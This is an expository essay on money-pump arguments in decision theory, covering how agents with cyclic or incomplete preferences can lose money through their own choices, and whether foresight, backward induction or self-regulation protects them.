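# Money pumps without an exploiter: how agents with cyclic or incomplete preferences can lose by their own choices

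## How an agent can lose by its own choices

A money pump is a known series of choices in which an agent, by following its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and philosophers and economists use it to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational. In the usual example, a trader notices the pattern and takes the agent's money one exchange at a time. The same loss can occur without a trader, which is called self-pumping. For example, an agent choosing routes on an ordinary road map can face the same series of choices and end up just as poor, even though nobody arranged the choices or gains from them.

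This kind of loss belongs to a wider class of problems, in which each choice in a series may seem to suit a person's concerns well but the series as a whole serves them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem and says it arises because the person's choices are spread out over time.

### Preferences, gaps and cycles

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of such arguments, defines three relations between options X and Y by whether an agent ranks one at least as high as the other. The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. It has a preferential gap if it ranks neither at least as high as the other. Gustafsson's example of a gap is an apple and an orange that someone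 cannot compare. A more serious example, which he takes from Sartre, is the choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country.

Indifference and a gap may feel much the same to an agent, who leans neither way in either case. Making one option slightly worse distinguishes them. A souring of an option is a version that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. When that respect is money, A− stands for A with a small payment by the agent. Someone indifferent between two train seats will take the second as soon as the first costs a dollar extra, but someone torn between two careers may well stay torn after one of the salaries drops by a dollar. Gustafsson defines a case as indifference if any souring would break the tie. Preferences that contain at least one gap are incomplete.

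Cyclic preferences rank every pair of options, but the rankings form a circle. In Gustafsson's example, a drinker compares coffee with one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) and three lumps (C). She can't taste a difference of one lump, and when she can't taste a difference she prefers less sugar, so she prefers A to B and B to C. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she prefers C to A. None of these three preferences is foolish on its own.

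Cyclic preferences can also arise without unusual tastes. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so an agent who always sides with the majority has cyclic preferences. So does an agent who compares options on three criteria and chooses whichever wins on two of them, if the criteria rank the options in the same pattern as the voters.

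### The standard money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) contains the first story of this sort. Mr. S. may become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full professorship to the associate post because the prestige outweighs a small difference in pay, and he prefers the associate post to the assistant one for the same reason. But he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because the larger difference in salary matters more to him than the title. The department head, who knows all this, lets him move up from assistant to associate for $25, and from associate to full professor for another $25. The head then offers to arrange the assistant post, which Mr. S. prefers to the full professorship even though he has just paid $50 to move up from it.

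Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's main complaint was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, rather than the $50. They held that a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers nothing else on offer, but whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show Mr. S. paying for what he could have kept; on his reading, the story shows only that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. They credit the example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. The term "money pump" dates from 1965.

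Davidson and colleagues also distinguished cyclic preferences from a change of mind. A man who wants coffee in the morning but not at night doesn't have cyclic preferences, because coffee in the morning and coffee at night are different options. They would have withdrawn their verdict on Mr. S. if they had learned that he changed his view of the jobs halfway through. In later money pumps, the agent's preferences stay fixed throughout.

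The current standard version is easiest to follow as a decision tree, a diagram in which each point of choice (a node) branches into the available options. The agent starts with A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

- At the first node it may keep A or trade it for C.
- If it traded, it may keep C or trade it for B.
- If it traded again, it may keep B or trade it for A−.

The tree can end in A, C, B or A−. At each node the agent prefers what the trader is offering to what it holds, so it accepts all three trades and finishes with A−. If it had refused the first trade, it would have kept A.

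The last trade works only if the agent will accept some loss to get A. Gustafsson assumes that a strict preference comes with some margin, so that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers some soured version of A, perhaps only very slightly worse, to B. Without this assumption, the agent could escape by never accepting a loss in a trade. The souring could be a fee, an hour of lost time or a spoonful of unwanted sugar, as long as the agent cares about it.

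Decision theorists call a money pump forcing if rationality requires every step towards the loss, and non-forcing if rationality allows every step but does not require all of them. We would expect a non-forcing pump when the agent has a preferential gap between two options and could choose either. Which steps rationality requires depends on how the agent should take its later choices into account, and there are four competing approaches to this.

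The agent in the story chooses myopically, treating each choice as if it were the only one. A naive chooser picks the plan that is best now without asking whether it will keep to it later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices and takes them into account now. It does this by backward induction, solving the last choice first and working back to the present. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Much of the disagreement between sophisticated and resolute choosers is about Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still be reached, not on options already passed.

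A naive chooser can lose even if it knows the whole decision tree and starts with a plan that costs nothing. None of the four endings is best, since each ranks below another. Gustafsson therefore gives the agent a weaker rule: discard an option only if some rival beats it and also beats everything that it beats. This rules out only A−, because A beats both A− and B, the option that A− beats. The agent may therefore set out for B, intending to stop there. When it arrives, A is no longer available and A− still beats B, so the agent pays to get A−.

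### Taking the trader away

The standard money pump doesn't depend on the trader's motives, and an agent can go through the same cycle by travelling a route instead of accepting offers. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) described an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives from one to the next and back to where it began, spending time and energy for no gain. Omohundro called such a weakness a vulnerability, "something that burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective."

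He also gave two animal examples. Dogs chase their tails, and a bird he once watched mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. These examples are weak evidence about cyclic preferences. The bird had a false belief. If the rival had been real, a bird with orderly preferences would have attacked it too. This bird kept losing because it never learned what it was attacking.

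In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) retells his story from the previous year with different cities, this time with an agent circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago. He separates two dangers that the story of the trader combines. An agent can slip into a circular preference and use up its resources without anyone else's involvement, and other agents can also find the circular preference and exploit it.

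*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an essay on why one might expect advanced AI to have orderly preferences, gives the example of someone choosing pizza. He prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. He is about to receive a mushroom slice but pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts a free switch to onion and another back to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy is strictly better. He credits Omohundro with a version in which no one offers the agent trades: an agent with circular preferences over being in Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

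The repeated travel may not be a waste. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, objects that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep moving between them, despite the time and money it takes. That seems right, and the example as Omohundro and Yudkowsky tell it doesn't say when the traveller prefers to be in each city, or for how long. Until it specifies what the traveller cares about, an observer cannot tell whether the traveller is losing money to cyclic preferences or just commuting.

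### Three cities and 300 days

Suppose one-way roads run from city A to city C, from C to B, and from B back to A. An agent starts in A, and once a day for 300 days it can either take the road out of its current city or stay. Each trip costs it $1 in fuel and wear on the car. It cares only about which city it lives in at the end and how much money it has left. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it would pay more than $1 for each of these improvements, no matter how much it has already spent.

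A myopic agent treats the first day as its only chance to move. It prefers paying $1 to live in C over staying in A, so it drives to C. On the second day it drives to B by the same reasoning, and on the third it drives back to A, having spent $3. By the end of the last day it has completed this circuit 100 times and is living in A, $300 poorer than an agent that never moved.

There are 2 to the power of 300 ways to fill the calendar with trips and rests, but the result depends only on the number of trips, from 0 to 300, so there are 301 possible results. Three trips make a full circuit, so any result that takes three or more trips is worse than the one that takes three fewer, which leaves the agent in the same city with $3 more. Removing all the results that are worse in this way leaves three: A for nothing, C for $1 and B for $2. The agent's preferences among these are still cyclic. It prefers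 C for $1 to A for nothing, B for $2 to C for $1, and A for nothing to B for $2. So even if the agent can see the whole calendar in advance, it has no best plan.

A sequence of choices is dominated if the agent ranks its result below the result of another sequence that was open to it. For an agent with cyclic preferences, every sequence is dominated, including the one in which the agent stays at home, so the label applies too easily to be very informative. Mr. S. faced the same problem. The $300 loss is more telling, because A with $300 less is a souring of A and would be worse than A however the agent resolved its preferences among the cities.

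An agent's loss can come from the structure of its preferences, from ignorance of what is coming, or from failure to look ahead. The last two can cost it money even if its preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a traveller with an orderly ranking likes B best and pays $1 on Monday for a road to B that will be free on Tuesday. If nobody had announced the change, she lost the dollar through ignorance. If it had been announced and she treated Monday as her only chance, she lost the dollar by not looking ahead. Either way, she ends with a souring of something she could have had. But without a cycle in her preferences, she cannot make a series of moves, each for its own sake, that brings her back to where she began with less money. As long as her ranking stays fixed and nothing surprises her, each such move takes her higher in that ranking.

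Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not be a sign of irrationality. The agent in the three cities meets this condition, since it has the map and the calendar on the first morning. But it still has two faults, cyclic preferences and a habit of treating every day as the last, and we can't tell from the $300 loss alone which one is responsible. In the standard pump, foresight would have been enough to prevent the loss, since an agent using backward induction stops at C and pays nothing. But that agent faces only three offers, and a refusal ends the series, whereas an agent that stays in a city can still leave the next morning.

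## The view that looking ahead is enough to stop the loss

A simple reply to the money pump is that an agent who sees the loss coming can stop trading. Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, calls this the foresight response and describes it as common. It goes back at least to Frederic Schick's 1986 article *Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps*. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, applies it to Mr. S., who may "get the drift" after paying the department head for two moves and refuse further trades. By then he has spent $50, but he has not returned to the option he started with, so he hasn't yet paid for something he could have kept for free.

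Such a late refusal is harder to justify in the standard pump. An agent that has traded A for C and then C for B is finally offered A−, which it prefers to B. If it refuses because it has worked out what the trader is doing, it keeps the option it likes less. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* describes an agent that accepts this and will "just refuse the trade", even if that means taking options it likes less at some steps, because it cares about where it ends up.

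In his notes, Gustafsson credits Schick with another answer. Perhaps the agent prefers A− to B in general, but prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A", so its refusal agrees with its preferences. Gustafsson objects that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any series of choices look rational, because some description will remove every apparent inconsistency. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this dispute by refusing one step earlier.

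### Solving the standard pump from the end

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, use "foresight" for a combination of two things, knowing the offers in advance and being prudent about them. The prudent agent works backwards through the decision tree:

- At the third node it would hold B and could pay to get A−. It prefers A− to B, so it would pay.
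- At the second node it would hold C and could trade it for B. It knows that it would not stop at B, so the real choice is between C and A−. It prefers C even to A without a payment, so it would refuse.
- At the first node it holds A and can trade it for C. It knows that it would then stop at C. It prefers C to A, so it trades.

The agent makes only the one trade that benefits it, giving up A for C, and pays the trader nothing. This differs slightly from the foresight response as Dougherty describes it, in which the agent refuses to trade at all.

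The case for this solution is strong. The agent never acts against its preferences, and it needs neither willpower nor a memory of earlier offers. None of the four endings is best, so the agent would have no clear way to pick one from the whole list. Backward induction replaces that choice with a series of choices between two endings, and the agent has a definite preference in every pair. The agent ends up with C even though it prefers B, but it could have had B only by stopping there, and it correctly predicts that it would have gone on to pay for A−.

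### What the agent has to know

Backward induction starts from the last offer, so the agent has to know which offer is last. Suppose the trader presents each offer as the only one. The agent trades A for C, expecting to keep C. When an unexpected second offer arrives, it trades C for B, and when a third arrives, it pays to trade B for A, ending with A−. It has used backward induction correctly each time, but on a tree with only one node, so it behaves like a myopic agent. If it had expected two offers, it would have kept A, because it would have foreseen trading C for B and it prefers A to B.

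The surprised agent loses because the trader knows something that it doesn't, which could also happen to someone with orderly preferences. Gustafsson rules out such cases by requiring that the agent know the whole set-up in advance. His notes mention a refinement by Briggs, who suggests asking whether the trader behaves as the agent expects, rather than whether the trader knows more than the agent. The trader who keeps coming back with another "only" offer fails this test too.

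The agent also has to predict its own later choices correctly, which the naive chooser fails to do.

### Why a refusal has to end the series

In the standard pump, the agent can end the series by refusing. Similarly, a job offer often lapses when the candidate turns it down. We can add this feature to the three cities by supposing that the first time the agent stays put for a day, its road closes for good.

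If the agent were still travelling on day 300, it would be in B with $299 spent, and it would pay one more dollar to reach A. On day 299 it would be in C. Driving on would leave it in A with $2 less, and it prefers C, so it would stay. On day 298 it would be in A, and one more dollar would take it to C, where it would stop, so it would drive. The choices alternate in this way back to day 1, with the agent driving on even-numbered days and staying on odd-numbered ones. Day 1 is odd, so the agent never leaves home and spends nothing. If there were 299 days instead, the agent would drive on odd-numbered days, so it would spend $1 to reach C on the first day and stay there. A myopic agent would drive every day in either case.

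So looking ahead protects the agent here however many days the calendar has. But whether the agent ends up in A or C depends on whether the number of days is even or odd, which has nothing to do with what either city is like. The standard pump has three offers, an odd number, so the agent makes one trade there.

Looking ahead protects the agent only if the road closes, and in the original calendar it doesn't. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz have also built a pump in which, unlike in the standard one, accepting an offer ends the series and refusing it leads to another offer. An agent using backward induction pays in this pump.

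How much this matters depends on whether foresight is meant to show that an agent is rational or only to protect its money. Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational cannot depend on which situations they happen to meet. If cyclic preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, he counts them as irrational everywhere, so an escape that works only in some decision trees doesn't make them rational. An agent that only wants to keep its money needs an escape that works in the situations it is likely to face, and in many of those a refused offer does lapse.

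### Self-regulation

Another proposal, called self-regulation, aims to protect the agent even where backward induction would lead it to pay. Gustafsson's notes trace it to Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016) and mention a similar idea from Cubitt and Sugden (2001). Before acting, the agent considers the results of all its available plans and identifies those it would be willing to choose directly. It then avoids, if it can, any option that may lead through rationally permitted choices to a result outside that group. In the standard pump, the group contains every result except A−, by the same rule that Gustafsson gives the naive chooser.

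The rule makes a difference in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's reversed pump. The agent starts with A, and the first offer is to pay a small sum and keep A with no more trades (A−). If it declines, it will be offered B, which it can predict it would accept. An agent that uses backward induction pays, because it prefers A− to B. A self-regulating agent declines, because it would not have chosen A− directly, and it ends up with B for free.

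Gustafsson's main objection is that the self-regulating agent should still pay, because it knows that declining will leave it with B, and it prefers A− to B. Under the rule, it turns down A− because A would have been better, even though it knows it won't get A. Gustafsson concludes that an agent with these preferences acts irrationally if it declines.

Gustafsson reports two replies by Ahmed. The first is that self-regulating agents avoid the exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson answers that this is beside the point, because he is asking whether rationality rules out cyclic preferences. That is fair given his question, but Ahmed's reply matters to anyone asking whether the agent will end up poorer, because self-regulation does save the agent money in this pump. Ahmed's second reply is that an agent should take an option that, given what it will choose later, leads to a result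 it would have chosen directly from all the plans. Gustafsson objects that this is basically self-regulation again, so it cannot be used to defend self-regulation.

### A pump that works against self-regulation

Gustafsson also describes a case in which a self-regulating agent does pay. His version uses gambles over soured options, but we can restate it with the three cities. Suppose that the agent would pay more than $2 to move from A to C, from C to B or from B to A. Its employer will post it to one of the cities at random, with a one-third chance of each. Before the draw, the agent can pay $1 to make the posting final. If it doesn't, it can pay $2 after the draw to move to the city it prefers to the one drawn.

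| What the agent does | If the lot falls on A | If the lot falls on B | If the lot falls on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays nothing and never moves | A | B | C |
| Pays $1 before the draw | A, $1 poorer | B, $1 poorer | C, $1 poorer |
| Moves after the draw | C, $2 poorer | A, $2 poorer | B, $2 poorer |

The agent can predict that it will move after the draw wherever it is sent, because it will always prefer the next city. Moving will still leave it with a one-third chance of living in each city, but with $2 less. Before the draw, it therefore has a choice between losing $1 and losing $2, and it pays the $1. It could have had the same chances by paying nothing and then staying where it was sent.

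Self-regulation doesn't prevent this. The agent would not have chosen either of the two losing results directly, since it prefers the free lottery to both. But the rule requires it to avoid such results only if it can, and it can't, given how it will choose after the draw. The rule therefore forbids neither option, and the agent takes the cheaper one. An ordinary administrative fee and an ordinary cost of moving could produce the same loss without anyone exploiting the agent.

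The argument assumes that the agent prefers one lottery to another if both give it the same chances of the same cities and the first leaves it with more money, which seems hard to deny. However, an agent with these preferences could also compare the lotteries one draw at a time. Whichever city it is sent to, it would rather pay $2 to move on than stay for free, so by this test moving after the draw looks better than the free lottery. Gustafsson notes that these two ways of comparing lotteries are each plausible but together rule out this kind of cycle. A defender of cyclic preferences could reject the first way and compare draw by draw, but an agent that did so would turn down the $1 fee and then spend $2.

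### Defending the preferences themselves

An agent that always avoids the loss might still have faulty preferences. Levy compares money pumps with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability. The philosopher David Lewis remarked that few people offer such bets, and that anyone who anticipates such an offer can refuse it. In his view, the real fault is that the person values the same transaction in two contradictory ways, and refusing to bet doesn't remove that fault. The same criticism could apply to an agent that avoids a pump by looking ahead but keeps its cyclic preferences.

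In 2013 Gustafsson tried to show the fault in cyclic preferences without relying on trades. He argued that Mr. S. would be dissatisfied with whichever of the three posts he chose. Levy replies that preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would seem cowardly. With all three on offer, he may happily choose Rome, which seems cultured rather than cowardly.

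One could answer that Maurice's preferences were never cyclic, since staying at home as a coward and staying at home with a clear conscience are different options. Levy accepts that some cycles cannot be explained away like this, but he argues that even then the agent may have a separate preference about the choice among all three options. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that Mr. S. can never be satisfied, but it doesn't help the agent facing the lottery, whose loss comes entirely from choices between two options.

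Other defenders blame the way the agent makes decisions. Bales (2017), in the thesis *Expanding the bounds of rationality*, argues that our default response to a money pump should be to condemn the agent's way of deciding rather than its preferences. This fits the standard pump well, since a myopic agent and a prudent one can have the same cyclic preferences and only the myopic one pays. It is less convincing when the agent knows everything, thinks ahead and still pays, unless it has failed to use some better way of deciding.

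In *Self-Defeating Self-Governance*, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou (2023) discusses people who defeat their own values while fully informed and while nothing foreign to those values is guiding them. She connects this pattern with cyclic and incomplete preferences. As Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, Andreou regards such preferences as rationally permissible and gives up the assumption that a rational agent always acts on its preferences. On her view, reason may sometimes require the agent to choose against them to avoid defeating itself. This would justify the late refusal in the standard pump, where the agent keeps B even though it prefers A−. But an agent that refuses for this reason isn't relying on foresight alone, because it has to hold back from a trade it still wants to make, much as it would if it were keeping to a plan.

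## The view that cyclic preferences lose even with foresight

In the standard pump, an agent that uses backward induction, called a sophisticated chooser, escapes because a refusal ends the series. For some years this looked like a general defence. Edward McClennen, one of the main critics of sophisticated choice, accepted in 1990 that sophisticated choosers escape the pump, and Wlodek Rabinowicz argued the same in 1995. In the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that they do not escape. His *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) changes only what happens after a refusal.

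### A trader who comes back

In the new pump, a refused offer comes back at the next stage. There are three stages, and the offers follow the usual order: C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. What the agent holds at the end therefore depends only on how many times it has accepted. It has A if it never accepted, C if it accepted once, B if it accepted twice and A− if it accepted every time. (Rabinowicz charged a small fee for each trade, but one fee at the end is enough.) An agent using backward induction starts from the last stage:

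- At the third stage it holds A, C or B. The offer is for something it prefers to what it has, and nothing will follow, so it would accept.
- At the second stage it may hold C. Accepting would bring it B and then A−, while refusing would leave it with C, which it would later trade for B. It prefers A− to B, so it would accept. If it still holds A, accepting would lead to B and refusing would lead to C, so again it would accept.
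- At the first stage, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. It prefers A− to B, so it accepts.

The agent makes all three trades and pays to end up with what it had at the start. Refusing an offer doesn't prevent this, because the persistent trader Rabinowicz describes keeps making offers, and the agent knows that it would accept every later one.

He also proves that this happens for any number of stages and any number of options in the cycle. At the last stage the agent accepts, for the reason just given. At any earlier stage, if the agent would accept at each of the m stages after it, refusing leads to m further trades and accepting leads to m + 1. The extra trade takes the agent one step further round the cycle, to an option it prefers by more than the price of a trade, so it accepts. The proof assumes that the small payment never reverses a preference, however many payments the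 agent has already made.

Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose rationally when all the options are available, and vicious if it can't. The cycle produced by majority voting may well be benign, since one could treat the three options as equally worthy of choice. But an agent with a benign cycle loses in this pump too, because it only ever gets to choose between two options at a time.

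### A road that stays open

The trader's persistence matters only because it keeps the next exchange available. A road that stays open does the same. In the original three-city calendar, an agent that stays put today can still drive tomorrow. Suppose the agent has the same preferences as before but now uses backward induction.

On day 300 the agent drives, whichever city it is in, because the next city is worth more than $1 to it and it has no later choices to consider. Now suppose that k days remain, counting today, and that the agent would drive on every later day. It will make k trips if it drives today and k − 1 if it stays. Driving today leaves it one city further on and $1 poorer at the end, which it prefers. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. The agent therefore drives on all 300 days, completes the circuit 100 times and ends in A with $300 less.

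The table shows what the agent compares on the first morning, for calendars of different lengths. It starts in A each time.

| Days in the calendar | Result if it stays on day 1 | Result if it drives on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, nothing spent | C, $1 spent |
| 2 | C, $1 spent | B, $2 spent |
| 3 | B, $2 spent | A, $3 spent |
| 4 | A, $3 spent | C, $4 spent |
| 300 | B, $299 spent | A, $300 spent |

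In every row the agent prefers the result on the right. Living in A with all its money appears only in the first row, because with a longer calendar the agent knows it would not stay at home every day. Only the one-day calendar does it no harm. With two days it spends $2 to end in B, which it likes less than A, where it began. From three days on, every circuit wastes $3. With 299 days, for instance, the agent spends $299 to end in B, when it could have got there for $2.

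A small budget would limit the loss but not prevent it. If the agent had only $200 for fares and its preferences held down to the last dollar, it would foresee making 200 trips whether or not it drove today, and it would end in B with none of the $200 left.

When the road closes after the first day of rest, the same agent spends at most $1. With the road open it behaves exactly like the myopic agent, although it knows on the first morning how the 300 days will end. So neither ignorance nor a failure to look ahead can explain the loss. That leaves the cyclic preferences and backward induction itself. (In an endless series, as Gustafsson notes, it is unclear how backward induction could even begin.)

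### Trust in oneself after a mistake

Before accepting the first trade in Rabinowicz's pump, the agent has to predict what it would do if it refused. But if backward induction is correct, refusing is irrational. The agent must therefore assume that after an irrational act it would still choose rationally and still trust itself to do so. Ken Binmore and others objected to this kind of assumption in the late 1980s. Someone who has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that irrational acts might become a bad habit.

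Gustafsson shows how such doubts could save the agent from a loss. Suppose it expects that if it accepted the first trade, it would foolishly refuse the next two and finish with C, whereas if it refused the first, it would accept the next two and finish with B. It prefers B to C, so accepting the first trade would be irrational. The agent expects that it would act foolishly only after that irrational choice, so its expectations are consistent with its being rational now. It refuses the first trade, finishes with B and pays nothing.

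The three-cities example is open to the same objection. An agent that had stayed at home for 50 days, against its own calculations, would have good evidence that it tends to stay at home. Rabinowicz suggests that in a fairly short series a confident agent could explain away a few lapses as isolated mistakes. This is plausible over three days but much less so over 300. So the $300 loss is certain only for an agent that would keep its confidence in itself whatever it had done.

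This objection has no force in decision problems that decision theorists call BI-terminating, where the move that backward induction selects at every node ends the series. We can defend backward induction in these problems by assuming only that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to be rational, at nodes it can reach without an irrational choice. We don't have to assume that it would stay rational even after an irrational choice.

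Game theorists had found a similar result for two-player games. In the centipede game, the players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue, and by backward induction the first player should end it at once. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, showed that the first player will do so if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach.

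### The centipede

Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, used the same idea for a single agent with cyclic preferences. The agent holds A. It can trade A for B, then B for C, and then C for A+, which is A with extra money. If it refuses a trade, the series ends. Each trade would leave the agent with something it likes less than what it gave up, since it prefers A to B, B to C, and C even to A+.

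At the third node the agent would keep C, so at the second node it would be choosing between B and C, and it would keep B. At the first node it is therefore choosing between A and B, so it refuses and the series ends. It has A, but accepting all three offers would have given it A and more money. An agent that could rank the four results from best to worst would get its favourite, because it could reach any of them and would not prefer a different result at any point on the way.

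The agent in the centipede misses a gain but doesn't give up anything it had, and nobody can make money from it this way. Gustafsson doesn't count missing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because agents with perfectly good preferences sometimes can't avoid it. His example is an endless series in which each offer adds a little more money, but an agent that never stops must give everything back and pay a fee. Wherever the agent stops, one more step would have given it more. But the example depends on the series being endless. The centipede has only three offers, and an orderly agent misses nothing there, so I think the missed gain still counts somewhat against cyclic preferences.

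### The Upfront Money Pump

In 2001 Rabinowicz still believed that nobody could exploit a far-sighted agent in a BI-terminating problem. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's reversed pump of 2020, which they call the Upfront Money Pump, showed that he was wrong. It turns the centipede round, with a cost at the start in place of the gain at the end, and here an acceptance ends the series. The agent holds A and gets up to three offers:

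- It may pay a small sum to keep A, which gives it A−.
- If it declines, it may trade A for B.
- If it declines again, it may trade A for C. If it declines that too, it keeps A for free.

At the third node the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second node it would give up A for B, even though it prefers A to B, because it knows that declining would lead to C. At the first node it takes A−, because declining would lead to B. So it pays to keep what it already had.

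Gustafsson and Rabinowicz defend this solution with a proof by contradiction that uses only the weaker assumption about trust. Suppose that declining the first offer is rational. The agent then reaches the second node without having done anything irrational, so it is still rational there and still trusts itself. If declining the second offer were also rational, the agent would know at the second node that it would take C after declining. But it prefers B to C, so declining the second offer is not rational, and the agent would take B. The agent can work this out at the first node, and it prefers A− to B. Declining the first offer is therefore not rational, which contradicts the original supposition.

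Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that an agent has a good reason to pay if it expects to take B if it declines. This is their reply to the objection that paying is also irrational, so that the agent goes wrong whatever it does.

The same strategy fails for the pump with repeated offers. For that pump, we would have to show that accepting the first trade leads to A−. But if refusing is the rational move, accepting may be irrational, and we can't infer from the weaker assumption what the agent would do after an irrational move.

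The loss can also be very large. Suppose the agent's cyclic preferences hold whenever the preferred option costs one cent more, however high the prices are. In the Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. If the agent declines, it is offered B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, then A, and so on down to C for one cent. If it declines everything, it keeps A for free. At the last offer it would pay one cent for C, at the offer before that two cents for B, and at the one before that three cents for A. The pattern continues back through more than a hundred million offers, so the agent accepts the first one and pays over a million dollars to keep A.

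The length of this series is less of a practical obstacle than it seems, because the agent accepts the first offer and never sees the others. The assumption about the agent's preferences is harder to satisfy, since few people would care about a difference between two cities in the same way after spending a million dollars. If the preferences held only up to a price of $500, the agent could lose only about $500 this way. The amount doesn't matter for Gustafsson's argument, which requires only that the agent pay something for what it could have kept for free.

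### Paying to be rid of one's own later choices

In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays only to end the trader's offers. It could ignore them for free, but it pays because it knows that it would not ignore them. We can therefore read the payment as the agent's way of avoiding its own later choices, and on this reading the trader is unnecessary.

Suppose a tenant in A can renew her lease today by spending an afternoon on paperwork. If she doesn't, a flat in B will fall vacant tomorrow, and if she passes that up, a flat in C will fall vacant the day after. If she turns down both flats, her old lease continues. With the usual cyclic preferences, she foresees that if she doesn't renew, she will take the flat in B, and she would rather stay in A and lose the afternoon. So she does the paperwork, which benefits nobody.

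The agent in the three cities would pay for the same kind of relief. On the first morning it expects to end up in A with $300 spent, so it would pay $299 to have the road closed for good. An agent that could rely on itself to stay at home would pay nothing for this.

Seen this way, the payment looks sensible. The agent can't make its later self decline the remaining offers, so it can't secure A for free, and A− is the best result it can get. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice seems rational given the agent's preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, pointing out that their cyclic structure prevents the agent from securing A.

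The philosopher Brian Hedden offers a different defence. He compares the agent at different times to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each choose rationally and still end up with a result worse for both than one they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things, whereas the agent has the same preferences at every node and knows what it has already done, so it should be able to coordinate with itself. This weakens the comparison, but the tenant still has to spend an afternoon protecting herself from tomorrow's choice, even though her preferences between every pair of cities will be the same tomorrow.

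### Pumps that need no predictions

Two other pumps don't rely on backward induction, so they avoid the dispute about it. In Dougherty's "deluxe" pump, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It may trade its unit of A for a unit of C, then a unit of C for a unit of B, and then a unit of B plus a small fee for a unit of A. The agent regards each trade as an improvement, whatever it does about the other two. If it makes all three, it ends up with one unit of each again and less money.

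Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's desire for another unit doesn't depend on how many it has. Jobs and cities don't fit this description. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also object that one choice might affect the next, because an agent that has acted irrationally once may do so again.

John Cantwell's pump is simpler, and we can restate it with the three cities. The agent must use one of three removal firms:

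- One firm will take it to A for $1 or to B for free.
- Another will take it to B for $1 or to C for free.
- The last will take it to C for $1 or to A for free.

Whichever firm it picks, the agent will pay $1 for the city it prefers of the two, even though another firm would have taken it there for free. It suffers this loss whether or not it correctly predicts what will happen.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reject this pump as an exploitation scheme because it isn't clear that anyone profits, and because the agent may end up better off than it started. For instance, an agent that begins in A and pays $1 to live in C prefers the result to its starting point. Both points are correct, but an agent can pump itself without anyone profiting, so only the second matters here. The possible improvement makes the loss less serious, though the agent still pays a dollar it didn't have to.

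The standard pump is not forcing for an agent that uses backward induction, because the agent should refuse the second trade. The pump with repeated offers is forcing if rational agents must trust themselves even after mistakes. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing without that condition, because rationality requires the one step that produces the loss. Cantwell's pump need not be forcing, even though the loss is certain, because rationality may allow the agent to pick any of the three firms.

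### Ambiguity aversion

The weaker assumption about trust also helps build pumps against agents without cyclic preferences. *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026) considers ambiguity-averse people, who dislike bets whose odds they can't judge. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and a second holds them in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball from each. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and likewise for black.

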